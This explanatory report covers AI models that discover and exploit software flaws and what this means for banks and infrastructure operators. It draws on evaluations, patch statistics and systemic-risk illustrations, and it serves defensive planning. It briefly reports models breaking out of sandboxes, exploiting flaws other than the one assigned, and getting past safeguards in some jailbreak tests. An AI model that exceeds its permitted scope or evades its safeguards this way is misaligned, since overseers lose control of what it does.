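# How banks and infrastructure operators assess AI that finds software vulnerabilities, and what assurance they can demand

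## Why are banks and infrastructure operators worried about AI that finds software flaws?

Banks, payment systems, airports, ports and power companies run on software that was mostly written by other people, and all of it contains mistakes. A mistake that an attacker could use to break in, steal data or stop a service is called a vulnerability. For decades, serious vulnerabilities in well-tested programs were hard to find because few people had the skill and the search took a long time. This gave everyone some protection, including firms that were slow to fix their systems.

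In 2026 the scarcity began to disappear as frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time, became able to read large bodies of code, find flaws that the makers had missed and often write working attacks. When the AI company Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in *Project Glasswing* (2026), it reported thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It listed banking, logistics networks and power grids among the systems that depend on such code. Financial authorities reacted within days, and most of the analysis published since has come from finance. Much less exists on transport and energy, though they use many of the same software components.

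### The life of one flaw

wolfSSL is an open-source software library that billions of devices use to set up encrypted connections. Part of its job is to check certificates, the digital documents with which a website proves that it belongs to, say, a particular bank. The code for that check contained a mistake. In the flaw's official public record, MITRE's *wolfSSL ECDSA Certificate Verification* (2026), the affected versions run from 3.12.0 up to the repaired 5.9.1, so the mistake had survived a long series of releases.

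Software flaws can go unnoticed for decades. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used in many firewalls. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. A flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about is called a zero-day, and no patch exists for it. Other people may know about it, though. *A Mythos moment?*, a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) bulletin by Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026), points out that there is a black market in zero-days. Buyers there have no reason to tell the maker about the flaw.

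In the wolfSSL case, the first known finder was friendly. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*, Claude found the flaw on 26 March 2026, and the company reported it to the library's developers, who acknowledged it the same day. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, involves telling the maker privately and waiting for a patch before publishing anything. By convention, the finder waits 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) adds that Mythos Preview had built an exploit, a working method of using the flaw. An attacker could have used it to put up a fake bank website that looked perfectly legitimate to customers.

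The patch, a software change that removes the vulnerability, came out on 8 April, thirteen days after the report. It was one of 21 security fixes in the same release, according to heise online's *Security vulnerability*, which told administrators to install it. A day later the flaw appeared in the public catalogue as CVE-2026-5194. A CVE number is a shared identifier for a flaw, and it usually comes with a severity score from 0 to 10. The score is higher when a flaw is easy to exploit, needs no special access and would do serious damage. This flaw scored 9.3, and scores of 9 or above are rated critical.

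Publishing a vulnerability helps attackers as well as defenders. The CVE entry links to the code change, so from 9 April anyone could compare the old and new code and work out the flaw. Anthropic withheld its own analysis until 2 June, but a competent attacker would not have needed it. After publication, each user's safety depends on how quickly they install the patch.

Installing a patch is often the slowest part of fixing a flaw. A bank has to test the patch against the other systems that touch the software, and may have to take a service down to apply it. Many owners of devices that use wolfSSL cannot install a patch themselves, because the library is built into a router or an industrial controller and they must wait for the manufacturer to issue an update. According to BeyondMachines' *wolfSSL Patches Critical Certificate Forgery Vulnerability Affecting Billions of Devices*, older devices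 may never get one, and the only protection is then to isolate them from the internet and monitor them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had noted no exploitation of the wolfSSL flaw by 21 April, but that covers only the first two weeks after the patch.

An attacker could have struck before March with a zero-day, during the thirteen days while the developers worked, or afterwards against anyone who had not yet updated. The key measure for a defender is the remediation window, the time available to fix or shield a system before a usable exploit exists. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), a paper from the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, states that the gap between discovery and exploitation has shrunk from weeks to minutes. A security officer quoted in *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) also describes a shrinking gap, but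 puts the change at months to hours.

Organisations were already behind on repairing software flaws. Crisanto and colleagues cite figures from the telecoms company Verizon showing that in 2025 organisations fully repaired only 26% of the vulnerabilities that CISA classes as critical, down from 38% the year before. Aldasoro and colleagues count about ten new critical CVEs a day in 2022–25 and almost twenty a day after 1 April 2026, though they caution that growth in the software industry and in security research also raises the number. By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source software, who had patched 75. Many of the reports were still within the 90-day period, so the share patched should have risen later, but some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

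### Why the same search helps attackers and defenders

An AI model that searches code for flaws finds much the same ones whoever runs it. A bank's security team can use the results to repair the bank's systems, and a criminal can use them to break in. Kutler and Weldon report that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in a speech on 1 May that Mythos lets firms find and deal with their own weaknesses, but that malicious users could use it to find and exploit the same ones.

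A defender who finds a flaw has to get it patched and then get the patch onto every affected machine, while an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that making flaws easier to find can shift the advantage towards attackers, even when both sides adopt the new tools at the same pace. They see finance as especially exposed because its firms are heavily targeted, closely connected and dependent on long chains of shared code and outside suppliers.

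AI that finds software flaws can also help defenders. Developers can search a program before releasing it, which outsiders cannot do, and a flaw is useless to attackers once everyone has installed the repair. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic expects software to end up much safer than it is today, but sees danger in the interim, while discovery is fast and repair is slow. The company sells these models and has an interest in that forecast. Still, its distinction between the interim and the long run seems right, and banks and infrastructure operators have to get through the interim first.

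Some specialists doubt that so much has changed. Crisanto and colleagues point out that finding a flaw is only one part of an attack, since the intruder must also choose a target, obtain and keep access, and avoid detection. On this view, AI mainly saves time and effort on existing methods, while weak log-in controls and known but unpatched flaws remain the leading causes of breaches. This is a fair point, but if known, unpatched flaws are already a main way in, a sharp rise in their number makes the existing problem larger.

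No firm can expect to fix every flaw before attackers exploit it. Supervisors therefore care about prevention and also about operational resilience, which is a firm's ability to keep its critical services running through a disruption and to restore them afterwards. For a bank, that might mean customers can still make payments while engineers rebuild a compromised system.

### From April to December 2026

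Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but declined to release it to the public. Instead, it offered the model to a group of launch partners for defensive work only, under the name Project Glasswing. JPMorganChase was the only bank on the published list of partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

On the same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest US banks to the Treasury at short notice. Many were already in Washington for an industry meeting. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) lists the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those summoned; Jamie Dimon of JPMorganChase could not attend. The details come from anonymous sources, but Claims Journal's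 *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed on television that Bessent and Powell had discussed the cyber risks with the bankers. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign of concern about the whole financial system. The Bank of Canada met Canada's major lenders on the same subject that Friday.

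A week later, finance ministers and central bankers met in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Mythos dominated their discussions, although they had expected to talk about the conflict in the Middle East, private credit and government debt, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, a body of global regulators, called Mythos "a very serious challenge for all of us". Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said she did not think a governance framework for such models existed.

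The meetings also exposed a difference between those who had used the model and those who had only heard about it. Dimon said that it "shows a lot of vulnerabilities that need to be fixed", and several other large US banks were testing it. Most European banks and regulators had no access. One senior banker in Europe, who had little to go on except Anthropic's word, told the reporters that the matter was obviously serious if the company's account was true, but that it was too early to know.

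Anthropic soon had competition from OpenAI, which released GPT-5.5 to the general public on 23 April. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on expert-level cyber tasks. On 2 June Anthropic opened Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, and Poireault (2026) called the model "Mythos-class" in *New Anthropic Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All*. A Mythos-class model is at least as capable in cyber security as Mythos Preview. Fable 5 had safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5, a less restricted counterpart, was available only to vetted users, an arrangement known as gated access. A US export directive interrupted access to both models between 12 June and 1 July.

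Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, again describes one underlying model under two names, with Fable open to all and Mythos open to organisations that apply and qualify. Fable's filters block requests for exploits and for penetration testing (simulated break-ins) and pass them to an older model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that the new version blocked about 60% fewer cyber security requests than its predecessor in Anthropic's early testing, and that the company considers the safeguards just as robust. A bank cannot tell from the percentage alone whether the fall reflects fewer false alarms or more dangerous requests getting through.

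The concern also extends to the encryption that programs rely on. On 2 December 2026, US security agencies said that several AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use, but that these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The National Security Agency urged a faster move to newer encryption, chiefly on the government's most sensitive networks, because adversaries are already collecting data to decrypt later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). This also matters to banks, which hold a lot of data that would still be valuable to attackers in ten years.

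### AI that a firm buys and AI that others use against it

JPMorganChase has used Anthropic's model on its own systems since the first day of Glasswing. In December, Dimon nevertheless compared paying AI companies for protection against AI threats to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists", according to PYMNTS's *Banks Grow Weary Over Cost of AI-Powered Threat Protections* (2026). The comparison is hard on the developers, who do not carry out the attacks, but it brings together two risks that call for different remedies.

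When a firm buys an AI product, the product may make mistakes, leak data, act beyond its instructions or become unavailable. Crisanto and colleagues warn that where many firms rely on the same few AI providers, one provider's breakdown or policy decision can affect many firms and countries. The June export directive was a brief example. As a customer, though, the firm can question the supplier, negotiate a right to audit, keep logs of what the AI does, limit the systems it can reach and require a human to approve important actions. If the supplier's answers are poor, the firm can buy from someone else.

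None of this works on a model in an attacker's hands, because the attacker chooses the model and the bank or port under attack usually has no contract with the company that made it. The target would like to know how capable the model is, whether its safeguards stop misuse, and how soon a similar model will circulate without safeguards. The last question matters because anyone can download open-weight models and run them beyond the developer's control. The AI Security Institute estimated in July that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about four to seven months.

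Assurance here means evidence that a claim about a system or its safeguards is true, in a form that someone other than the claimant can check. Most of the assurance that firms can obtain today depends on a purchase, because supplier questionnaires, audit clauses and reviews of outside providers all require a supplier. A bank could apply these perfectly to every AI product it owns and still know nothing about the model that an attacker uses to enter its payment system through a flaw in a shared library. A port operator that has never bought an AI product faces the same threat and has no AI supplier to question.

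## How well can current models find and exploit flaws?

Finding a flaw is only one part of an attack. Researchers test separately whether a model can find flaws, turn them into exploits and complete an intrusion, which means getting from the first compromised machine to the data or systems the attacker wants to steal or disrupt. A model can be good at one of these and poor at another. The wolfSSL case went as far as an exploit, and entering a bank's payment system would take further steps.

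Most of the detailed figures date from spring 2026 and cover Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The autumn models have fewer results, but those results are much stronger, especially on complete intrusions.

### Completing an intrusion

Evaluators test how well a model finds and exploits flaws on a cyber range, a simulated company network. They give the model a starting point and a goal, and it works without human help. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, the hardest range it has built. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's two Astra models solved the range in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

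Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its network has separate corporate, management and research domains, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and endpoint protection (software that looks for malicious activity on each machine) (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The security firm SpecterOps helped AISI build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the architecture. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for the models to find, but AISI planted none in this one. The models started with a network connection but no log-in details for the company's systems, and had to gain administrator control of the research domain.

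*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on a test network, or range, built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs that finished. The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

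The test was easier than AISI intended because a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The result is therefore better evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one. AISI had also switched off one built-in Windows protection, which worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked recent patches. Nobody monitored or responded to alerts. The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations now depend on cloud services for log-in and security.

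Some of the other differences from real life probably made the task harder. Intruders benefit from having real users to deceive and a clutter of old systems, and Zero Energy had neither. Zorz also reports that AISI thinks bigger budgets, better supporting software or human guidance could each have improved the results.

In April, the best available model could only sometimes complete a much easier range, The Last Ones. This is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended corporate network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a summary of AISI's April results, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports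 that GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, so a model's abilities can change noticeably while its name stays the same.

AISI's ranges also include Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Such systems are a form of operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed on this range, but *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* attributes the failure to the ordinary office-network part, so it revealed little about the model's skill with industrial equipment. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. Three successes on one simulated plant are weak evidence of how it would perform against a real port or power company, because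 their equipment varies a great deal from site to site.

### Turning a known flaw into an exploit

Many flaws only make a program crash, and turning a crash into control of the machine takes further work. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could do that work on 898 known flaws in real software. Of these, 520 came from ordinary programs, 185 from the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers, and 193 from the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. For each flaw, the model received the source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw. It then had two hours to get its own code running on the target with privileges it should not have had. To prove it had succeeded, it had to retrieve a hidden value that it could not reach legitimately. A second AI agent checked that it had used the assigned flaw and not an easier one.

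Mythos Preview produced 157 working exploits, about one for every six of the 898 flaws. GPT-5.5 produced 120, GPT-5.4 produced 54 and Claude Opus 4.6 produced 15. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview roughly two months after releasing Opus 4.6 in February, and the newer model produced about ten times as many exploits. The two-hour limit also restricted Mythos Preview, which kept adding successes when the researchers allowed six hours, while Opus 4.6 stalled within the first half hour. The highest possible score is unknown because some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit.

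These figures are for targets with their standard protections switched off. The researchers then switched the protections on and repeated the tasks that each model had solved. Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. Decades-old defensive techniques stopped most of the exploits, so modern, well-configured systems are better protected than an old controller or payment terminal that lacks these defences.

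The autumn figures are higher. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, against 17% for Mythos Preview in the original study. The scores are only loosely comparable unless OpenAI used the same time limit and settings. GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a separate test of exploit writing, so OpenAI rebuilt that test with flaws from the previous three months. The score then fell to 39.0%. This lower score is more useful to a bank, because the time it has to fix a flaw depends on how quickly someone can exploit it once it becomes known.

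Wang and colleagues also recorded cases in which the model took control of the target through a different flaw from the one assigned. Mythos Preview did this in 69 cases and GPT-5.5 in 90. Usually the model came across a more useful flaw nearby, but sometimes it abandoned the assigned flaw as unusable and searched for another. The researchers did not count these cases as successes, but the result would be much the same for the owner of a real system.

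### Finding flaws that nobody knew about

Discovery is harder to score because nobody has a list of the flaws that remain to be found. The security company Irregular tests models by giving them concrete objectives on real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored between 14% and 17% at each level. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

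Project Glasswing provides evidence from widely used software. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of its models' findings in open-source projects, which listed 37,966 candidates on 2 November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude has produced, before anyone has checked it. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%) as real. VPN Central's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview found over 10,000 serious security flaws* gives the May rate as 90.8% of 1,900 reviewed findings.

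The 94.2% confirmation rate is high, but it does not necessarily apply to the other 31,590 candidates, because Anthropic gives priority to the findings that look most serious and the reviewed ones are not a random sample. The 6,009 also include flaws that someone else had already reported, and real flaws that developers are unlikely to fix, for example because the affected code is hard to reach.

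Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to developers by November, of which developers had patched 629. It sent 3,225 of the reports directly, without a check by an outside firm, and these may fare worse. The security vendor VulnCheck criticizes the whole project in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), noting that the developers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. VulnCheck also counts 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knows of only two that attackers have exploited. That last number is weak evidence about the quality of the findings, though, because coordinated disclosure aims to get flaws fixed before attackers use them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared VulnCheck's criticisms with Anthropic's data and concluded that some are valid and others rest on a misreading.

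Counts by severity are less complete. Claude, the outside firm and the software's developers may each rate a flaw. Of the 95 CVE records that the dashboard listed publicly on 2 November, 10 are labelled critical, 42 high, 35 medium and 8 low. They include a critical flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, and high-severity flaws in the Linux kernel and the database PostgreSQL. Banks use all three. Another high-severity flaw affects open62541, a library that industrial machines use to exchange data. The 95 records exclude flaws still within their disclosure period, so they may not be representative of the rest.

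In May Anthropic gave a much larger figure of over 10,000 serious flaws. Readers cannot check this figure against the dashboard because the dashboard covers only open-source software. KIberblick notes that outsiders cannot see the flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products.

### How fast the models are improving

AISI measures the trend with capture-the-flag tasks, short exercises in which a model must break into a self-contained system and recover hidden text. The tasks test individual skills, such as working out what a program does without its source code, and range from beginner level to problems for people with at least ten years' experience. On the expert tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6% and GPT-5.4 52.4%, according to gentic.news. The gap between the top two means little, since AISI reported 73% for Mythos Preview in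 April. No model could complete tasks at this level before April 2025.

The close scores are evidence that Mythos Preview was not unique. Some people also took them as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the model's danger, an argument that Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) discusses. But banks have more to worry about because two companies reached the same level within weeks than they would if only one had.

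AISI measures progress by working out how long each task would take a human expert, then finding the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, that length was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length models could handle at that success rate had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown about 5.9 times a year. It published the estimate in May. The previous estimate, from November 2025, was a doubling every eight months, or about 2.8 times a year.

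Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, but AISI could not tell whether they marked a new rate or a single jump because its tasks had become too easy. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time under a deliberately low cap on computing. The estimated doubling time is also less reliable because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. But the estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and the research organisation METR found a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general. The Zero Energy results fit a fast trend, although a pass on one range cannot be converted into a doubling time.

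AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It compared the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, with older closed models. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on the short tasks, but got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, almost seven months older, on the ranges. Open-weight models can also be cheaper to run. A full-length range run cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro.

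Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart assessed Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its open-weight release. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it "significantly below" the newest frontier models. Forkast (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for US frontier models. But it completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts and averaged 17 steps, close to Opus 4.6's 16. The Decoder judged that the results fit the four-to-seven-month pattern.

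If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have been due between August and November 2026. AISI cautioned that it could not predict from this estimate whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. Security teams can still assume a lag of four to seven months when planning, though the estimate is based on only a handful of models.

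### What an operator can infer about its own systems

The headline results come from models with their safeguards switched off, and an attacker with an ordinary account faces more resistance. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any exploit. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to get round its safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still gets through, and a patient attacker can try many times. Attackers can often remove the safeguards from an open-weight model altogether.

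GPT-6.2 Astra worked its way through a carefully configured network alone, for less than the price of a day's consultancy. Operators can reasonably stop assuming that only a rare team of specialists could do this. The NCSC drew a similar lesson from Zero Energy and told organisations to reassess their risk. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC advises IT teams to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours.

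The model succeeded in all 12 runs, but they took place on the same network, so they show that it is consistent there and show little about how often it would succeed against a particular bank or airport. A bank with many thousands of machines, cloud log-ins and several outside suppliers differs from Zero Energy in ways that could help or hinder an intruder. The Last Ones is even less like such a bank, because it has about 20 machines and the attacker already has a foothold.

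The largest gap in the evidence concerns detection. AISI's ranges have had no human defenders, and in July AISI noted that they also had no penalty for setting off alerts. A real intruder might be locked out after the first mistake. These tests therefore can't show whether a competent security team would have stopped Astra, or whether Astra would have acted more stealthily if it had needed to.

Operators can test their defences against these running times. A team would have had about 15 hours to notice the median GPT-6.2 Astra run and just over five to notice the fastest. A bank can run an exercise to see whether its staff would spot and contain an intruder in that time on a Sunday. It can also check which of its machines lack the standard protections that defeated most of the ExploitGym attempts. Familiar weaknesses deserve attention first, because Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing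 ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC said in November that none of the weaknesses exploited in the AI-assisted attacks it had seen were new.

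## How could a software flaw become a financial crisis?

An intruder who takes control of one bank's network can badly harm that bank without disrupting others. Most cyber incidents in finance have stayed local like this. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole. Its *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) says the system has stayed stable partly because attacks rarely succeeded, seldom overlapped and cost a lot to coordinate. It argues that frontier models weaken all three protections. The ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026) announced that its board had raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June.

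Several things have to go wrong before a flaw in one program threatens the whole financial system. Attackers must be able to use the flaw before firms repair it, and firms must fall behind on repairs. Several firms must then fail at about the same time, and the damage must spread to firms that nobody attacked. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), a note from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), argues that AI brings few new kinds of attack and is dangerous mainly because it lets attackers find and use flaws faster, more often and in more places at once. Neither the IMF note nor the ESRB report estimates the probability of a crisis.

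### When the exploit arrives before the patch

Firms' patching routines depend on attackers needing time. Coordinated disclosure gives the software's maker time to prepare a patch. Published reports of a flaw often describe only a theoretical attack, and an attacker still has to build a working exploit and adapt it to a particular target. The ESRB calls these delays time buffers and reports that current AI models can shorten the whole sequence to well under a day. UK regulators gave a similar warning in November, according to *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (Financial News, 2026).

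A simple subtraction gives a firm's exposure, counting both times from the moment the patch comes out:

exposure = time to install the patch − time to build an exploit

If the exploit takes longer than the installation, the exposure is zero.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bank takes 14 days to install a patch. If attackers need three weeks to build an exploit, the bank finishes a week before them. If they need half a day, the bank is exposed for 13.5 days. Patching in 3 days would cut that to 2.5 days. When exploits arrive this quickly, the bank's exposure depends almost entirely on how long it takes to patch. Better AI could add at most another half day, even if it produced exploits instantly.

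Half a day is a bad case, and the bank would have longer with many flaws. GPT-6 Astra scored only 39.0% when OpenAI tested it on writing exploits for recent flaws. An exposed bank may also escape attack, or its other defences may hold. But the formula leaves out zero-days, which expose a firm before it has any patch to install.

As in the wolfSSL case, attackers can find a flaw by studying its patch. The ESRB reports that current models can do this consistently and very quickly. It warns of "unpatchable time windows", in which a firm would have to test and install a patch faster than an attacker can work backwards from it. Some critical systems cannot be patched safely that quickly.

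Adrian and colleagues support the claim about speed with data from the website Zero Day Clock. Since 2018, the average time between a flaw's publication and the first confirmed attack has fallen sharply, and a growing share of attacks have come on or before the day of publication. The direction of this trend is more reliable than its steepness. The data cover only exploited flaws, and they may exaggerate the recent fall if they group flaws by year of publication, because attacks that come a year or more after publication cannot yet be counted for flaws published in early 2026.

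The IMF note also cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first compromised machine to others, 65% less than the year before. Attacks were therefore already speeding up before Mythos Preview. Most of the attacks CrowdStrike detected used no malicious software and moved through authorised routes. Faster patching would do little to stop an intruder with a stolen password.

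Patching faster can itself cause outages. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, and the ESRB cites estimates that it cost the largest US companies more than $5 billion. Andrew Bailey (2026), the governor of the Bank of England, warned Parliament's Treasury Committee in a letter that a much larger volume of patches could become a systemic risk even without malicious use of AI, because hurried changes cause errors and outages. If one urgent patch in 500 broke something important, a bank that installed two a day would cause itself one or two serious incidents a year.

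A bank that can neither patch a system safely nor accept the risk of leaving it unpatched can switch it off. During a global cyber security threat in October 2026, security agencies urged organisations to update immediately or take systems offline (Morina, 2026, *Central banks monitoring global cyber security threat*). Taking a payment system offline protects the data but stops a service that customers need.

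### When repairs fall behind

The number of flaws matters as well as the time each one takes. Critical CVEs rose from about seven a day in 2018–21 to ten a day, then nearly doubled to almost twenty in spring 2026. Aldasoro and colleagues suggest that AI coding tools may explain both increases. The first followed the release of OpenAI's programming interface in 2020 and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in 2021, and the second coincided with Mythos Preview and other new models.

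This evidence is thin because the latest count covers only the seven weeks to 18 May. Those weeks produced over 400 more critical CVEs than the earlier average. Anthropic's reports to open-source developers can explain only a small part of that increase, because the developers had patched few of its serious findings by then. Other people were also searching with other tools, and Glasswing partners were repairing their own products.

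Figures from individual software makers are better evidence because the makers know how they found the flaws. Aldasoro and colleagues report that monthly security fixes in Firefox rose sixfold after the announcement of Mythos Preview. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) puts the peak at 423 fixes in one month, about 20 times the normal rate, presumably measured from a different baseline. It also reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, published 26 CVEs in its May update instead of the usual five or fewer. Frontier models scanning the company's own code found most of them.

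A second illustration combines the BIS counts with two invented numbers: a tenth of all critical CVEs affect one bank, and the bank can fix 1.5 a day. If ten are published worldwide each day, the bank receives one and can keep up. If twenty are published, it receives two, falls behind by half a flaw a day, and has a backlog of about 45 after 90 days. If it fixes them in order, the next flaw waits 30 days before anyone starts on it. Doubling the workload has raised the wait from nothing to a month, all of which counts towards the installation time in the exposure formula.

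The result is sensitive to the assumptions. The bank would keep up if fewer than 7.5% of the twenty concerned it. But a backlog takes a long time to clear. Hiring enough staff to fix two a day would only stop it growing. If publication fell back to ten a day, the bank would still need another 90 days to catch up.

Firms rank flaws by severity, by how likely an attack is and by how much damage it would do, then fix the worst first. This works well when few flaws are severe, but when a large share are, the ranking no longer narrows the list much. Ranking also takes time, because staff have to assess each flaw against the systems it affects. The ESRB expects that firms will defend against some attacks while knowingly leaving themselves open to others.

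Ranking flaws by severity also fails when an attacker can combine minor ones. One flaw might reveal where a program keeps its data in memory. Another might let an intruder overwrite that data, but only if they know the location. Each could receive a modest score, yet together they could give the intruder control of the machine. A list of 50 minor flaws contains 1,225 possible pairs. Most would be useless, but an AI model can test far more of them than a person would have the patience for. A bank that leaves minor flaws until last could therefore leave a serious combination unrepaired.

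The same overload can affect a bank's response to intrusions. If alerts arrive faster than staff can investigate them, the bank can either leave intruders in its network for longer or let software cut off suspicious machines automatically, which sometimes stops a legitimate service. Small firms have the hardest time because security tools, specialist staff and dealings with regulators cost them more per customer.

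### Why firms would fail together

A backlog of unrepaired flaws threatens the financial system, rather than a single bank, when many banks have the same flaw. Banks are likely to share flaws because they buy similar technology and build on the same open-source components.

A third illustration, also with invented numbers, shows the effect. Ten banks each have a 2% chance of a serious outage in a given month. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that at least five banks have one is about 7 in 10 million. If a single shared component causes every outage, all ten banks go down together, so the chance is 2%, about 27,000 times higher. Each bank's own risk is the same in both cases, so a supervisor who examined the banks one at a time would see no difference.

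Real banks fall somewhere between these extremes, but even a little sharing greatly raises the chance of banks failing together. If the shared component caused only a tenth of each bank's risk, the chance of at least five failing together would be about 0.2%, around 2,700 times what it would be with unrelated causes.

Adrian and colleagues distinguish between firms that use the same technology and firms that depend on the same supplier. With a shared library such as wolfSSL, each firm has to patch its own copies, so a repair can take months to reach everyone. A repair to a shared cloud service protects all its customers at once, but a failure there can stop them all. This can happen without a break-in at the supplier. The Bank of England notes that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could affect several institutions at once.

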